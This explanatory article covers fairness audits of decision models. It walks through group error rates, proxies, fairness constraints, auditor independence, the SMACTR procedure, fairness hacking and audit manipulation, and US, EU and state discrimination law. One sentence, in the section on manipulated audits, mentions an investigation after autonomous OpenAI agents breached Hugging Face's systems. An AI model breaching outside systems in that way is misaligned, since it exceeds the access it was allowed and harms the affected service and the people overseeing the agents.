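# Fairness audits and fairness constraints in algorithm design

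## What a fairness check on a model involves

A fairness audit is a documented check of a system against stated fairness standards, done by its developers or by outsiders. The systems are mostly statistical models that help organisations make decisions about people, such as which job applicants to interview, which borrowers to refuse or which welfare claims to investigate. Auditors compare groups that differ in a protected attribute. This is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which the law or the audit forbids unjustified differences in treatment or outcome. If the audit finds too large a difference, the developers can impose a fairness constraint, which is a limit on a measured difference between groups that the model must meet during training or in use.

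### From features to a decision

A model combines features, the recorded facts about a person, into a single number called the score. For a loan applicant, the features might be income, existing debts and years in the current job. In the simplest models, people choose the features and decide how much weight each one gets. Earnest Operations, a US student-loan company, started with a scorecard built from variables and weights that people expected to predict default, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the state's case against the company. More commonly, a training procedure sets the weights by searching for those that best reproduce the outcomes of past cases.

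The ideal score is the probability of the outcome Y given the features X, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where Y = 1 means that the borrower defaults. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, warns against reading a score as one person's own probability. If the scores are accurate, about 30 in every 100 borrowers with a score of 0.3 will default, but the score doesn't identify which 30.

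The lender then turns the score into a decision by refusing everyone whose score exceeds a threshold t. The right threshold depends on how much each mistake costs. Suppose the lender loses L when a borrower defaults and forgoes a gain of G when it refuses someone who would have repaid. If r is the applicant's probability of default, refusal costs less on average when r × L > (1 − r) × G, which rearranges to r > G / (G + L). If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a default costs four times what a good loan earns, the threshold drops to 0.2, and roughly four in five of the applicants just above it would have repaid.

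### Counting the errors in each group

In a hypothetical case, a lender has records of 200 past loans, including how each one ended. Half of the borrowers belong to group A and half to group B. The lender runs a new model on the original applications, and the model flags the people whose predicted risk exceeds the threshold, meaning the lender would now refuse them.

| | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
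|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | defaulted and flagged | 15 | 35 |
| False negatives | defaulted, not flagged | 5 | 5 |
| False positives | repaid, but flagged | 10 | 15 |
| True negatives | repaid, not flagged | 70 | 45 |
| Selection rate | all flagged ÷ whole group | 25% | 50% |
| Base rate | all who defaulted ÷ whole group | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | flagged defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 75% | 87.5% |
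| False positive rate | flagged repayers ÷ all repayers | 12.5% | 25% |
| Wrongly flagged share | flagged repayers ÷ all flagged | 40% | 30% |

Statisticians call the four counts at the top a confusion matrix, and every rate below follows from them. "Positive" here means only that the model flagged the person. In hiring, the positive decision is usually an interview. In default prediction it is a refusal, so a false positive is a creditworthy person who is denied a loan. *Classification* describes this reversal as a frequent source of confusion, and it helps if an auditor writes down what "positive" means before computing anything.

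The model is right about 165 of the 200 borrowers, 85 in group A and 80 in group B. Looking only at accuracy would miss that the model flags half of group B and a quarter of group A. Base rates explain part of that gap, since group B's members defaulted twice as often in these records. Comparing only people who repaid partly removes the effect of base rates, and members of group B were still twice as likely to face refusal. However, 40 per cent of the refusals in group A would have been wrong, against 30 per cent in group B.

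Both complaints are correct, but they use different denominators. The same ten people in group A make up 12.5 per cent of the 80 who repaid and 40 per cent of the 25 who were flagged. Formal definitions of fairness require equality in different rows of this table, so a model can meet one definition and fail another. A real lender rarely has such a complete table, because it can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

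### Why leaving out the protected attribute is not enough

A model can produce the results in the table even if the lender never gave it each person's group. Suppose that 80 of the 100 people in group B live in the east of a city, compared with 20 of the 100 in group A. A lender that refuses everyone from the east refuses 80 per cent of group B and 20 per cent of group A, even if it never records anyone's group. The address is then a proxy, a feature that correlates with the protected attribute and can stand in for it.

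Most proxies are less obvious. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A single visit is very weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such signals, and together they allow a fairly accurate guess. With enough features, a model trained without the protected attribute can therefore be nearly the same as one trained with it.

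An auditor can measure how strong the proxies are. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) train a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. They score it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen member of the group a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect identification. The team also introduced faults into the training data of seven datasets and tested the resulting models on clean data. Proxies mattered far more when the labels were biased, meaning that recorded outcomes wrongly counted against one group, than when the group was merely scarce in the data. This makes sense because a model can reproduce an error aimed at one group only if its inputs help identify the group's members.

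The Earnest case partly concerned a proxy, the Cohort Default Rate, which is the average rate of loan defaults at an applicant's college or university. The company's refinancing model included this variable until September 2017. The Attorney General's Office alleged that it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized in approvals and loan terms, and that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects. Earnest denied the allegations. Under the settlement, which the Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the company paid $2.5 million and agreed not to use the variable.

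How much does deletion help in practice? Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tried it on four policy problems in which the positive decision brought help or attention, and compared the true positive rates of the groups. Models built only for accuracy showed disparities of 30 to 100 per cent on all four. The effect of removing the protected attribute varied:

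- For school dropout in El Salvador, removing the student's age relative to grade narrowed the gap somewhat, at a moderate cost in precision.
- For classroom crowdfunding requests in the United States, removing the poverty level also narrowed the gap without closing it.
- For housing inspections in San Jose, removing median income changed neither fairness nor accuracy.
- For mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average.

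Facebook ran into the same problem on a much larger scale. It offered advertisers a tool called Lookalike Audiences, which finds users who resemble an existing list of customers. It later added Special Ad Audiences, a version that did not use demographic inputs. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) compared who received identical ads through each tool. The Special Ad audiences were skewed by gender almost as much as the Lookalike audiences, and the result for age was similar.

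Deleting an attribute can also do harm when it helps predict the outcome. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, women in the COMPAS data reoffend less often than men with the same score, so a score that ignores sex overstates the risk that women pose. Whatever a developer decides about the inputs, to fill in the two columns of the table the auditor still needs to know or estimate who belongs to which group.

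### Auditing, constraining and re-tuning

An audit finds and documents differences but does not change the model. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a practitioner chooses a measure, computes it on test data and compares the result with a fixed cut-off. For the invented lender, the cut-off might be a difference of 5 percentage points in false positive rates. The auditor finds a difference of 12.5 points and records a failure. Ordinary quality testing would not have caught this, because a model can run reliably and predict well on average and still exceed the cut-off.

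Constraining changes the model so that the difference stays within a limit. In the version that Lamba and colleagues tested, training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error L(θ), where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, subject to the condition

|FNR_A − FNR_B| ≤ ε

FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, and ε is the tolerance. They set ε at 0.0001, a hundredth of a percentage point, to remove the difference altogether. In the invented table the two rates are 25 and 12.5 per cent, so training under this condition would rule out that model even if no other model predicted better. Developers can also adjust the data before training, or the scores and thresholds afterwards. A constrained model still needs an audit on fresh cases, because training enforces the limit only on the training data.

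Re-tuning comes later, once conditions have changed. Suppose rising rents increase the recorded debts of group B, and the lender's model, unchanged since launch, now flags 21 of the group's 60 repayers instead of 15. The group's false positive rate has risen from 25 to 35 per cent. The lender might fix this by setting a new threshold or retraining the model on recent loans, and would then audit it again.

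The Earnest settlement requires the company to test its lending models for fairness every year, retrain or otherwise modify them to comply with anti-discrimination law, and test again after certain events. The examples listed include a model update, a credible complaint from an employee and new regulatory guidance, but not a change in the people who apply, so the lender might not notice such a change until the next annual test.

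### Who carries out the audit

An auditor may be an employee of the organisation that built or uses the model, a contractor it pays, or an outsider with no such tie. The literature has no settled names for these positions. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, calls them first-, second- and third-party auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) and *AI auditing* (2024) use "external" for different people.

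| | Employee | Paid contractor | Outsider without a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Audits the Auditors?* | first-party | second-party | third-party |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | internal | external | third-party |
| *AI auditing* | internal | internal | external |

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) reserves the term "third-party audit" for audits by an ostensibly independent body hired for the purpose, and notes that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits. Readers told that a model has passed an "external audit" therefore have reason to ask who paid for it.

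Internal auditors have the best access and timing. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that employees can examine training data and unfinished versions of a model before launch, when the organisation can still drop the project. Amazon dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. That case became public in 2018, but companies seldom disclose the results of internal audits or whether they acted on them.

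A contractor has some independence from the client, but the client pays and may control what the public learns. The hiring-software company pymetrics funded an audit in which two academics examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. Several pymetrics employees were among the authors of the published study, and researchers objected in an open letter to the company's marketing of it as a "third-party audit". HireVue, which also screens candidates, was criticized for misrepresenting its contractor's findings and for requiring people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) rank audits by independence. At the lowest level, the people who built the system review it themselves. Next comes review by another team under the same managers, then by an outside firm that the client pays.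 At the highest level, someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who can enforce a right of access. They place most third-party algorithmic audits at the second-highest level.

Independent auditors produced many of the findings that brought the subject to public attention. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates, as in the table, and showed that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants. Independent auditors often struggle to get information, and they have little legal protection if a company retaliates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an outside study of the social network's recommendation system, was based on only part of the code. It lists dead ends where an internal team could have asked the engineers.

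Limited access to a model may matter less than it seems when an auditor is measuring a gap between groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps in average prediction between two groups, then had simulated auditors estimate each gap using 4 to 100 queries. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the model's internal workings did. The classifiers had only five inputs and ran on synthetic data, so the result may not carry over to large commercial systems. The result also depends on the developer reporting the model's responses honestly. In a second experiment, where the developer could pass off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive.

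Fairness audits follow much the same order whoever conducts them. The auditor sets the scope, identifies the rules that apply, chooses a fairness measure and a tolerance for differences between groups, checks the data and tests the model. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, the developers constrain the model or adjust its thresholds, and the auditor tests it again. Once the model is in use, its operators keep tracking the same measures and retune the model when the measures change.

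## Setting up the audit: scope, people and documents

Much of a fairness audit takes place before anyone runs a test. The usual way of organising this work goes back to SMACTR, a procedure that Raji and colleagues published in 2020 for companies that audit their own systems before launch. It is named for its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces several documents, called artifacts.

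The team borrowed much of this paperwork from older industries. Aerospace engineers use checklists and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a systematic list of the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. US law requires documented design procedures from makers of medical devices, who keep the evidence in a design history file.

### The five stages of SMACTR

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary consulting firm, Company X, whose principles include non-discrimination, safety and privacy. One client wants a model that screens for child abuse. The other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles.

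| Stage | Who acts | Question to answer | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors, using the product team's requirements | What is the system for, and whom could it harm? | Use-case review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Auditors, who interview product and engineering staff | Who built which part, and how could it fail? | Stakeholder map, system overview, first FMEA |
| Artifact collection | Product and engineering teams supply documents, auditors check them | Is there enough documentation to begin testing? | Datasheet, model card, audit checklist |
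| Testing | Auditors | Does the system live up to the principles? | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers together | Should the system launch, and what must change first? | Updated FMEA, remediation plan, summary report |

During scoping, the auditors read the product requirements, look at similar systems elsewhere and consider who might be harmed if this one went wrong. They do very little work on the system itself. At worst, the photo booth would probably annoy or exclude a customer, while a mistake in abuse screening could break up a family or lead to a child's death. A board of people from varied backgrounds, including independent experts and members of marginalized groups, reviews the intended use because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

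In the mapping stage, the auditors record who contributed what so they know whom to ask later. They also begin the FMEA. In the abuse model, a false positive could separate a family that might have recovered, and a false negative could leave a child in danger. Raji and colleagues point out that choosing which error to reduce first is a question of values. The auditors interview staff partly to make such choices explicit. They also note that the smile detector may fail for people with autism or people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

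The two main documents in the third stage are the datasheet and the model card. A datasheet describes how a dataset was created and what it is suitable for. A model card covers how the model was built, its intended use and its performance for different groups. Company X's datasheet shows that 58 per cent of the faces in the training photographs are female, which is fairly balanced, but that 78 per cent belong to people aged 45 or under. The model card warns against treating a smile as evidence of happiness. If documents are missing, the auditors can sometimes require the product team to write them. Checklist items work better when staff have to describe what they did, because yes-or-no questions encourage box-ticking.

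The auditors then test for the failures listed in the FMEA, starting with the most serious risks. They test the smile detector on images that might confuse it and find that it works less well for some underrepresented groups. They run a range of user profiles through the abuse model, varying details that correlate with race or poverty, to see whether it has learned biased associations. They use a chart to rate each risk as high, mid or low, combining the likelihood of the failure with its severity.

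In the last stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a remediation plan with the engineers. For the photo booth, the plan might be to retrain the detector on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to switch it on. Company X could then launch the booth. The abuse model might stall or end at this stage, depending partly on whether the team can carry out its plan. The documents go into a design history file so that someone can reconstruct the key decisions later.

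### Later versions of the procedure

SMACTR is still a reference point for internal audits in late 2026, but *A Code-Level Audit of X* points out that the framework assumes cooperation from inside the company. Outsiders without access to engineers or design documents can't complete the mapping and artifact collection stages.

Other researchers have changed the audit's standard. Company X measures itself against its own principles, which are too general to produce a clear pass or fail. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which the auditor checks the system against specific criteria written in advance. The team tried this on New York City's law on hiring software, deriving criteria from the text of the law and from their own experience of testing algorithms. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses a newer seven-stage scheme by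 Ojewale and colleagues, in which one stage is discovering harms.

### Decisions to make before testing

Some decisions need to be written down before the auditors see any results, because afterwards everyone will know which choice would let the model pass.

One decision in planning an audit is who can block the release. Raji and colleagues treat the auditors' findings as advice for the company's leadership to consider. This is a weak safeguard if the person who decides is also responsible for meeting the launch date. A stronger plan names someone outside the product team who must approve the release, and states who, if anyone, can overrule that person. At the invented lender from the previous section, the approver might be the head of risk, whom the head of lending could overrule only by giving the board written reasons.

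The plan also has to define failure. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity a model must come and leave the question open, although they note that safety engineers usually set a threshold for tolerable risk. The lender's limit was a difference of 5 percentage points in false positive rates, but to apply it the auditor also needs to know which loans to test, what score leads to a refusal and how to count borrowers whose group is unknown. The plan should also say how to handle a group with too few members to give a reliable result, or the product team may treat an inconclusive test as a pass.

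A borrower may appeal a refusal, and a product team may appeal a failed audit. Whoever made the decision should not hear either appeal. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports that Fair CRISP-DM, a version of a common data-mining workflow, calls for an appeals process and planned audits from the start.

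Sometimes the right outcome is not to build the system. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) sort the reasons for stopping into six groups: ethical concerns, stakeholder feedback, development problems, organisational dynamics, lack of resources, and legal concerns. Several development problems are visible early. The team may be unable to measure what it wants to predict, or may have no reliable record of the true outcomes. Either problem also prevents a fairness audit. If an agency learns the true outcomes only for the families it investigates, the auditor can't calculate error rates for everyone else. The case for stopping is strongest when a mistake could do severe harm and the team has no credible way to prevent or even detect it.

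Organisations often decide to abandon a system late. Chappidi and Singh searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and identified 91 systems that organisations had abandoned. Of these, 77 (85 per cent) were already in use, and only about 5 per cent were abandoned at the proposal stage. The repository depends on public reports, so it will miss many projects that ended during planning. The figures can't show how often early review works, but they show that most of the abandoned systems the public hears about had already been used on people.

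### What developers do in practice

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners, mostly engineers and researchers, about projects in 23 countries. Their recruitment messages didn't mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people interested in it. Few interviewees worked the way SMACTR describes.

| What practitioners reported | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Fairness played no part in trade-offs with performance, usability or deadlines | 16 |
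| Missing features took priority over fairness | 16 |
| Little or no evaluation of fairness | 12 |
| General performance measures, such as accuracy, stood in for fairness measures | 11 |
| No official documentation of fairness requirements | 10 |
| Dedicated fairness documents, such as model cards or ethics approvals | 4 |
| Managers helped to interpret fairness requirements | 4 |
| Explicit fairness measures | 3 |

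One interviewee said a Covid-19 model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80 per cent. Using accuracy as a stand-in for fairness is a serious problem because, as with the invented lender, a model can be similarly accurate for two groups but have very different false positive rates.

Deadlines and client demands explain much of the rest. One interviewee called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another would deliver on time and tell the customer that some fairness issues remained unresolved. Only four interviewees treated fairness as a core value, and some of them would postpone a deadline to protect it. A data science manager said that fairness got lower priority unless someone had made it a product requirement, which is a practical reason to write release criteria early.

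These counts can't be generalized to the whole industry because the sample is small, 20 of the 26 interviewees had five years' experience or less, and the interviewers had to explain the concept of fairness to some of them. Written guidance for practitioners has a similar gap, though. For *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025), the same research group went through 400 search results for blog posts, reports and technical articles, kept 65 articles and extracted 686 short passages. Of the 202 passages on managing fairness requirements, 55 covered model training and bias mitigation, 31 monitoring and 30 data practices, but only 14 covered requirements and policy, and 9 testing. This suggests that developers can find much more advice on repairing a model than on deciding beforehand what it must achieve.

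### Favourable tests and manipulated audits

The main objection to internal audits is that developers who check their own work can choose the tests they expect to pass. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors have some interests in common with the company and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management.

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the practice of reporting only the measures that make a model look fair. The invented lender could do this without changing any figures, by publishing the share of refusals that were wrong, which was lower in group B, and leaving out the false positive rates. Its model would then seem to favour group B.

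A developer who can choose among several fairness tests is more likely to find one that a model passes by luck. Suppose a model that should fail has a 20 per cent chance of passing any single test by luck. With five independent tests to choose from, the developer has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one pass. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20 per cent. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows that developers can get a better result even on the same fairness measure by changing other choices in the evaluation. It recommends a multiverse analysis, in which the team calculates the result under many combinations of reasonable choices, so that readers can see whether a pass depends on one convenient combination.

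A fixed test plan removes much of this freedom. *Fairness Hacking* recommends discussing the measures before anyone builds or tests the model, and reporting confidence intervals, which show how much a result could vary by chance. Raji and colleagues point to surveys in taxation, which found that a fixed and vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to persuade companies to respect the results. The plan protects against selective reporting only if the developers can't quietly rewrite it, so someone else should hold a dated copy.

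Separate reporting lines are meant to protect auditors from pressure. In finance, internal auditors typically have unrestricted access to people and records, and the head of internal audit decides how they work and how much evidence they need. A fairness auditor with the same authority would not depend on the product manager for access or approval. Raji and colleagues draw this lesson by analogy and don't test it on AI teams.

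Neither safeguard helps if the auditor examines a different model from the one the public encounters. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that changes its answers for the auditor but not for its users. Auditors often have to announce an audit in advance, which gives the platform time to prepare. The paper proposes that the auditor collect cases with known correct answers and compare them with the platform's responses. If the platform has altered its responses to look fair, too many of them may be wrong. The auditor has to keep the cases private, because a platform that knows them can choose responses that look both fair and accurate. Even then, a platform can hide some unfairness without being detected.

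A company can also pass honestly and change the model later. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves if the new model must agree with the old one only on the cases that the auditor checked. With two groups of equal size s, the difference in selection rates can grow by at least

(N − B) / s

where B is the number of cases checked and N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap. The formula applies while B is smaller than N. For the invented lender, s is 100 and N is 75: the 50 people in group B whom the model did not flag and the 25 in group A whom it did. If the auditor checks 50 cases, and chooses them as well as possible, the gap in selection rates could still grow from 25 to 50 percentage points. This is a worst case, in which the company can set every unchecked decision as it likes. Ordinary models gave less room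 in the team's experiments, and larger audits reduced it further without removing it. The auditor therefore needs a way to confirm that the version in use is the version that passed.

Access to a model's internal workings can help outside auditors detect false answers, though detection was still far from certain in the manipulation experiment by Goyal and colleagues. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50, however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. Seeing two of the model's intermediate layers added a further 0.06 and 0.05, and a third added almost nothing.

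Companies may also grant access on terms that limit what an outsider can learn. Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation that followed a breach of Hugging Face's systems by autonomous OpenAI agents. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

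An independent auditor with wide discretion needs a fixed test plan as much as an internal one does. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit from an independent auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

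## Finding the laws and standards that apply

The rules for a model depend on the kind of decision it supports, where the affected people live and which characteristics the law protects there. Most of these rules are older than machine learning and apply to a hiring model much as they would to a paper test. An auditor should list them before choosing a fairness measure, because the same gap between groups can be lawful in one setting but not in another.

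### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, as when a lender deducts points from women's scores. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group disproportionately without a good enough reason. A claimant alleging disparate impact doesn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate.

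The second idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at much higher rates than white workers, and the company hadn't shown that they measured ability to do the work.

A disparate impact case moves the burden of proof back and forth. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) describes the sequence for housing, and employment law follows a similar one. In a case about a hiring model, it would run as follows:

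1. The rejected applicant identifies the practice, such as the model's cut-off score, and shows with statistics that it excludes one group disproportionately.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose and that the employer refused to adopt it.

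Removing a disparate impact can create disparate treatment. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main US law on employment discrimination, has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A developer who finds a gap between groups in a US hiring model therefore usually has to look for a different model or a new cut-off that applies to everyone.

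European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. Whoever uses the rule can defend it by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive gives no percentage at which a disadvantage becomes unlawful. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove there was none.

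Getting those facts can be difficult. In the *Meister* case of 2012, a German company had rejected an engineer twice, and she asked who had got the job. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to the information, although a court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination.

| Claim | What the developer needs to be able to show |
|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) or direct discrimination (EU) | Which inputs the model uses, why the team chose them, and that no one picked an input to stand in for a protected attribute |
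| Disparate impact (US) | Selection rates by group, evidence that the score predicts something the job or loan requires, and a record of the alternatives considered |
| Indirect discrimination (EU) | Results by group, the aim of the system, and why a less harmful method would not achieve it |

### The retreat of US federal agencies

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which the Federal Register published as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that impose such liability, and directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides similar state rules.

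According to the order, disparate impact liability forces employers to balance their results by race to avoid lawsuits. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She argues that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. The steps above partly support both views. An employer can defend a large disparity with good evidence that its test predicts performance, but gathering that evidence costs money, and adjusting the results might be cheaper.

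An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still sue on that basis. The order more immediately affects enforcement and the regulations that agencies wrote themselves.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026. The health department followed on 24 July without first inviting comments, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). Individuals can't enforce the Title VI impact rules themselves, because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that they have no right to sue under them.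 A hospital that uses a model to allocate care may still face claims under other laws.

Housing works differently. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its disparate impact rules and leave the standard to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). Repeal would not end disparate impact claims, because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them.

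### The legal status of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The figure is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention. A smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, so an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose in court. A larger difference may not count if it rests on very few applicants. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can also win by showing that its test is job-related and that no better alternative exists. The rule has no official role in lending or housing, although analysts there sometimes use it.

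The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that their approach to disparate impact and test validation conflicts with Title VII. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then dropped them from its hiring rules on 31 July. The EEOC sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. No final rule had appeared by early December.

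Until one does, employers still have to keep the records the guidelines call for. In June the White House extended approval for this recordkeeping until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). A final rescission would leave the statute and the earlier court decisions in place but remove the best-known official benchmark, so plaintiffs and employers would argue more about statistical significance.

The EEOC is also giving up data that it used to look for discrimination. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reported on 8 December that the commission had voted 2–1 to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers. In October, the commission had withdrawn its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Neither step prevents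 an employer from collecting group data for its own audit.

### Credit rules

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised an "effects test" (another name for disparate impact) for nearly fifty years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, removed the test in a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026.

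The legal dispute is about whether the statute allows claims based on effects. In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the text has no language about effects, unlike the laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims. The old regulation relied instead on congressional committee reports from 1975 and 1976, which cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit.

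Fair-lending groups and two companies that analyse models for discrimination sued in May 2026 to overturn the new rule. They didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, so it applies for now. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027.

The revised regulation still bars a credit scoring system from using any protected characteristic except age as a variable, and from counting old age against an applicant. Lenders also may not choose or apply a neutral feature as a proxy in order to favour or disadvantage a group. The invented lender that refused everyone from the east of the city, where most of group B lived, would break this rule if it used the address to keep group B out. If it used the address only because it predicted default, the refusals would probably be lawful under the regulation. For a mortgage, the Fair Housing Act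 would also apply, and the lender could lose a case under it even without intending to exclude group B.

Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises creditors to keep analysing disparate impact, both for this reason and because many states impose their own liability. The Earnest settlement, in which a state attorney general acted over a college-based proxy, came after the executive order.

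### California, Colorado and New Jersey

California's employment regulations on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years. The regulations don't require a bias audit, but a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the test was, and what the employer did about the results. A model is therefore harder to defend if nobody tested it, or if its developers found a problem and didn't fix it.

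New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025, while federal agencies were dropping theirs. The New Jersey rules cover employment, housing, lending and other areas, apply to automated tools, and set out the burden of proof at each stage. A lender operating in the state can't rely on the change to Regulation B.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, with risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments. The legislature first postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and human review. Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws still apply to decisions made with the help of a model.

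### The case against Workday

Courts are deciding whether the company that supplies a model can be liable alongside the employer. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, in 2023. He alleged that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs.

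In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In 2025 she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening* (2026) describes her 22 June 2026 ruling on amendments to the lawsuit. California law can apply to Workday even when the applicants and jobs are elsewhere, because the company allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. A claim that the software used gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability can also continue. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure for adding it.

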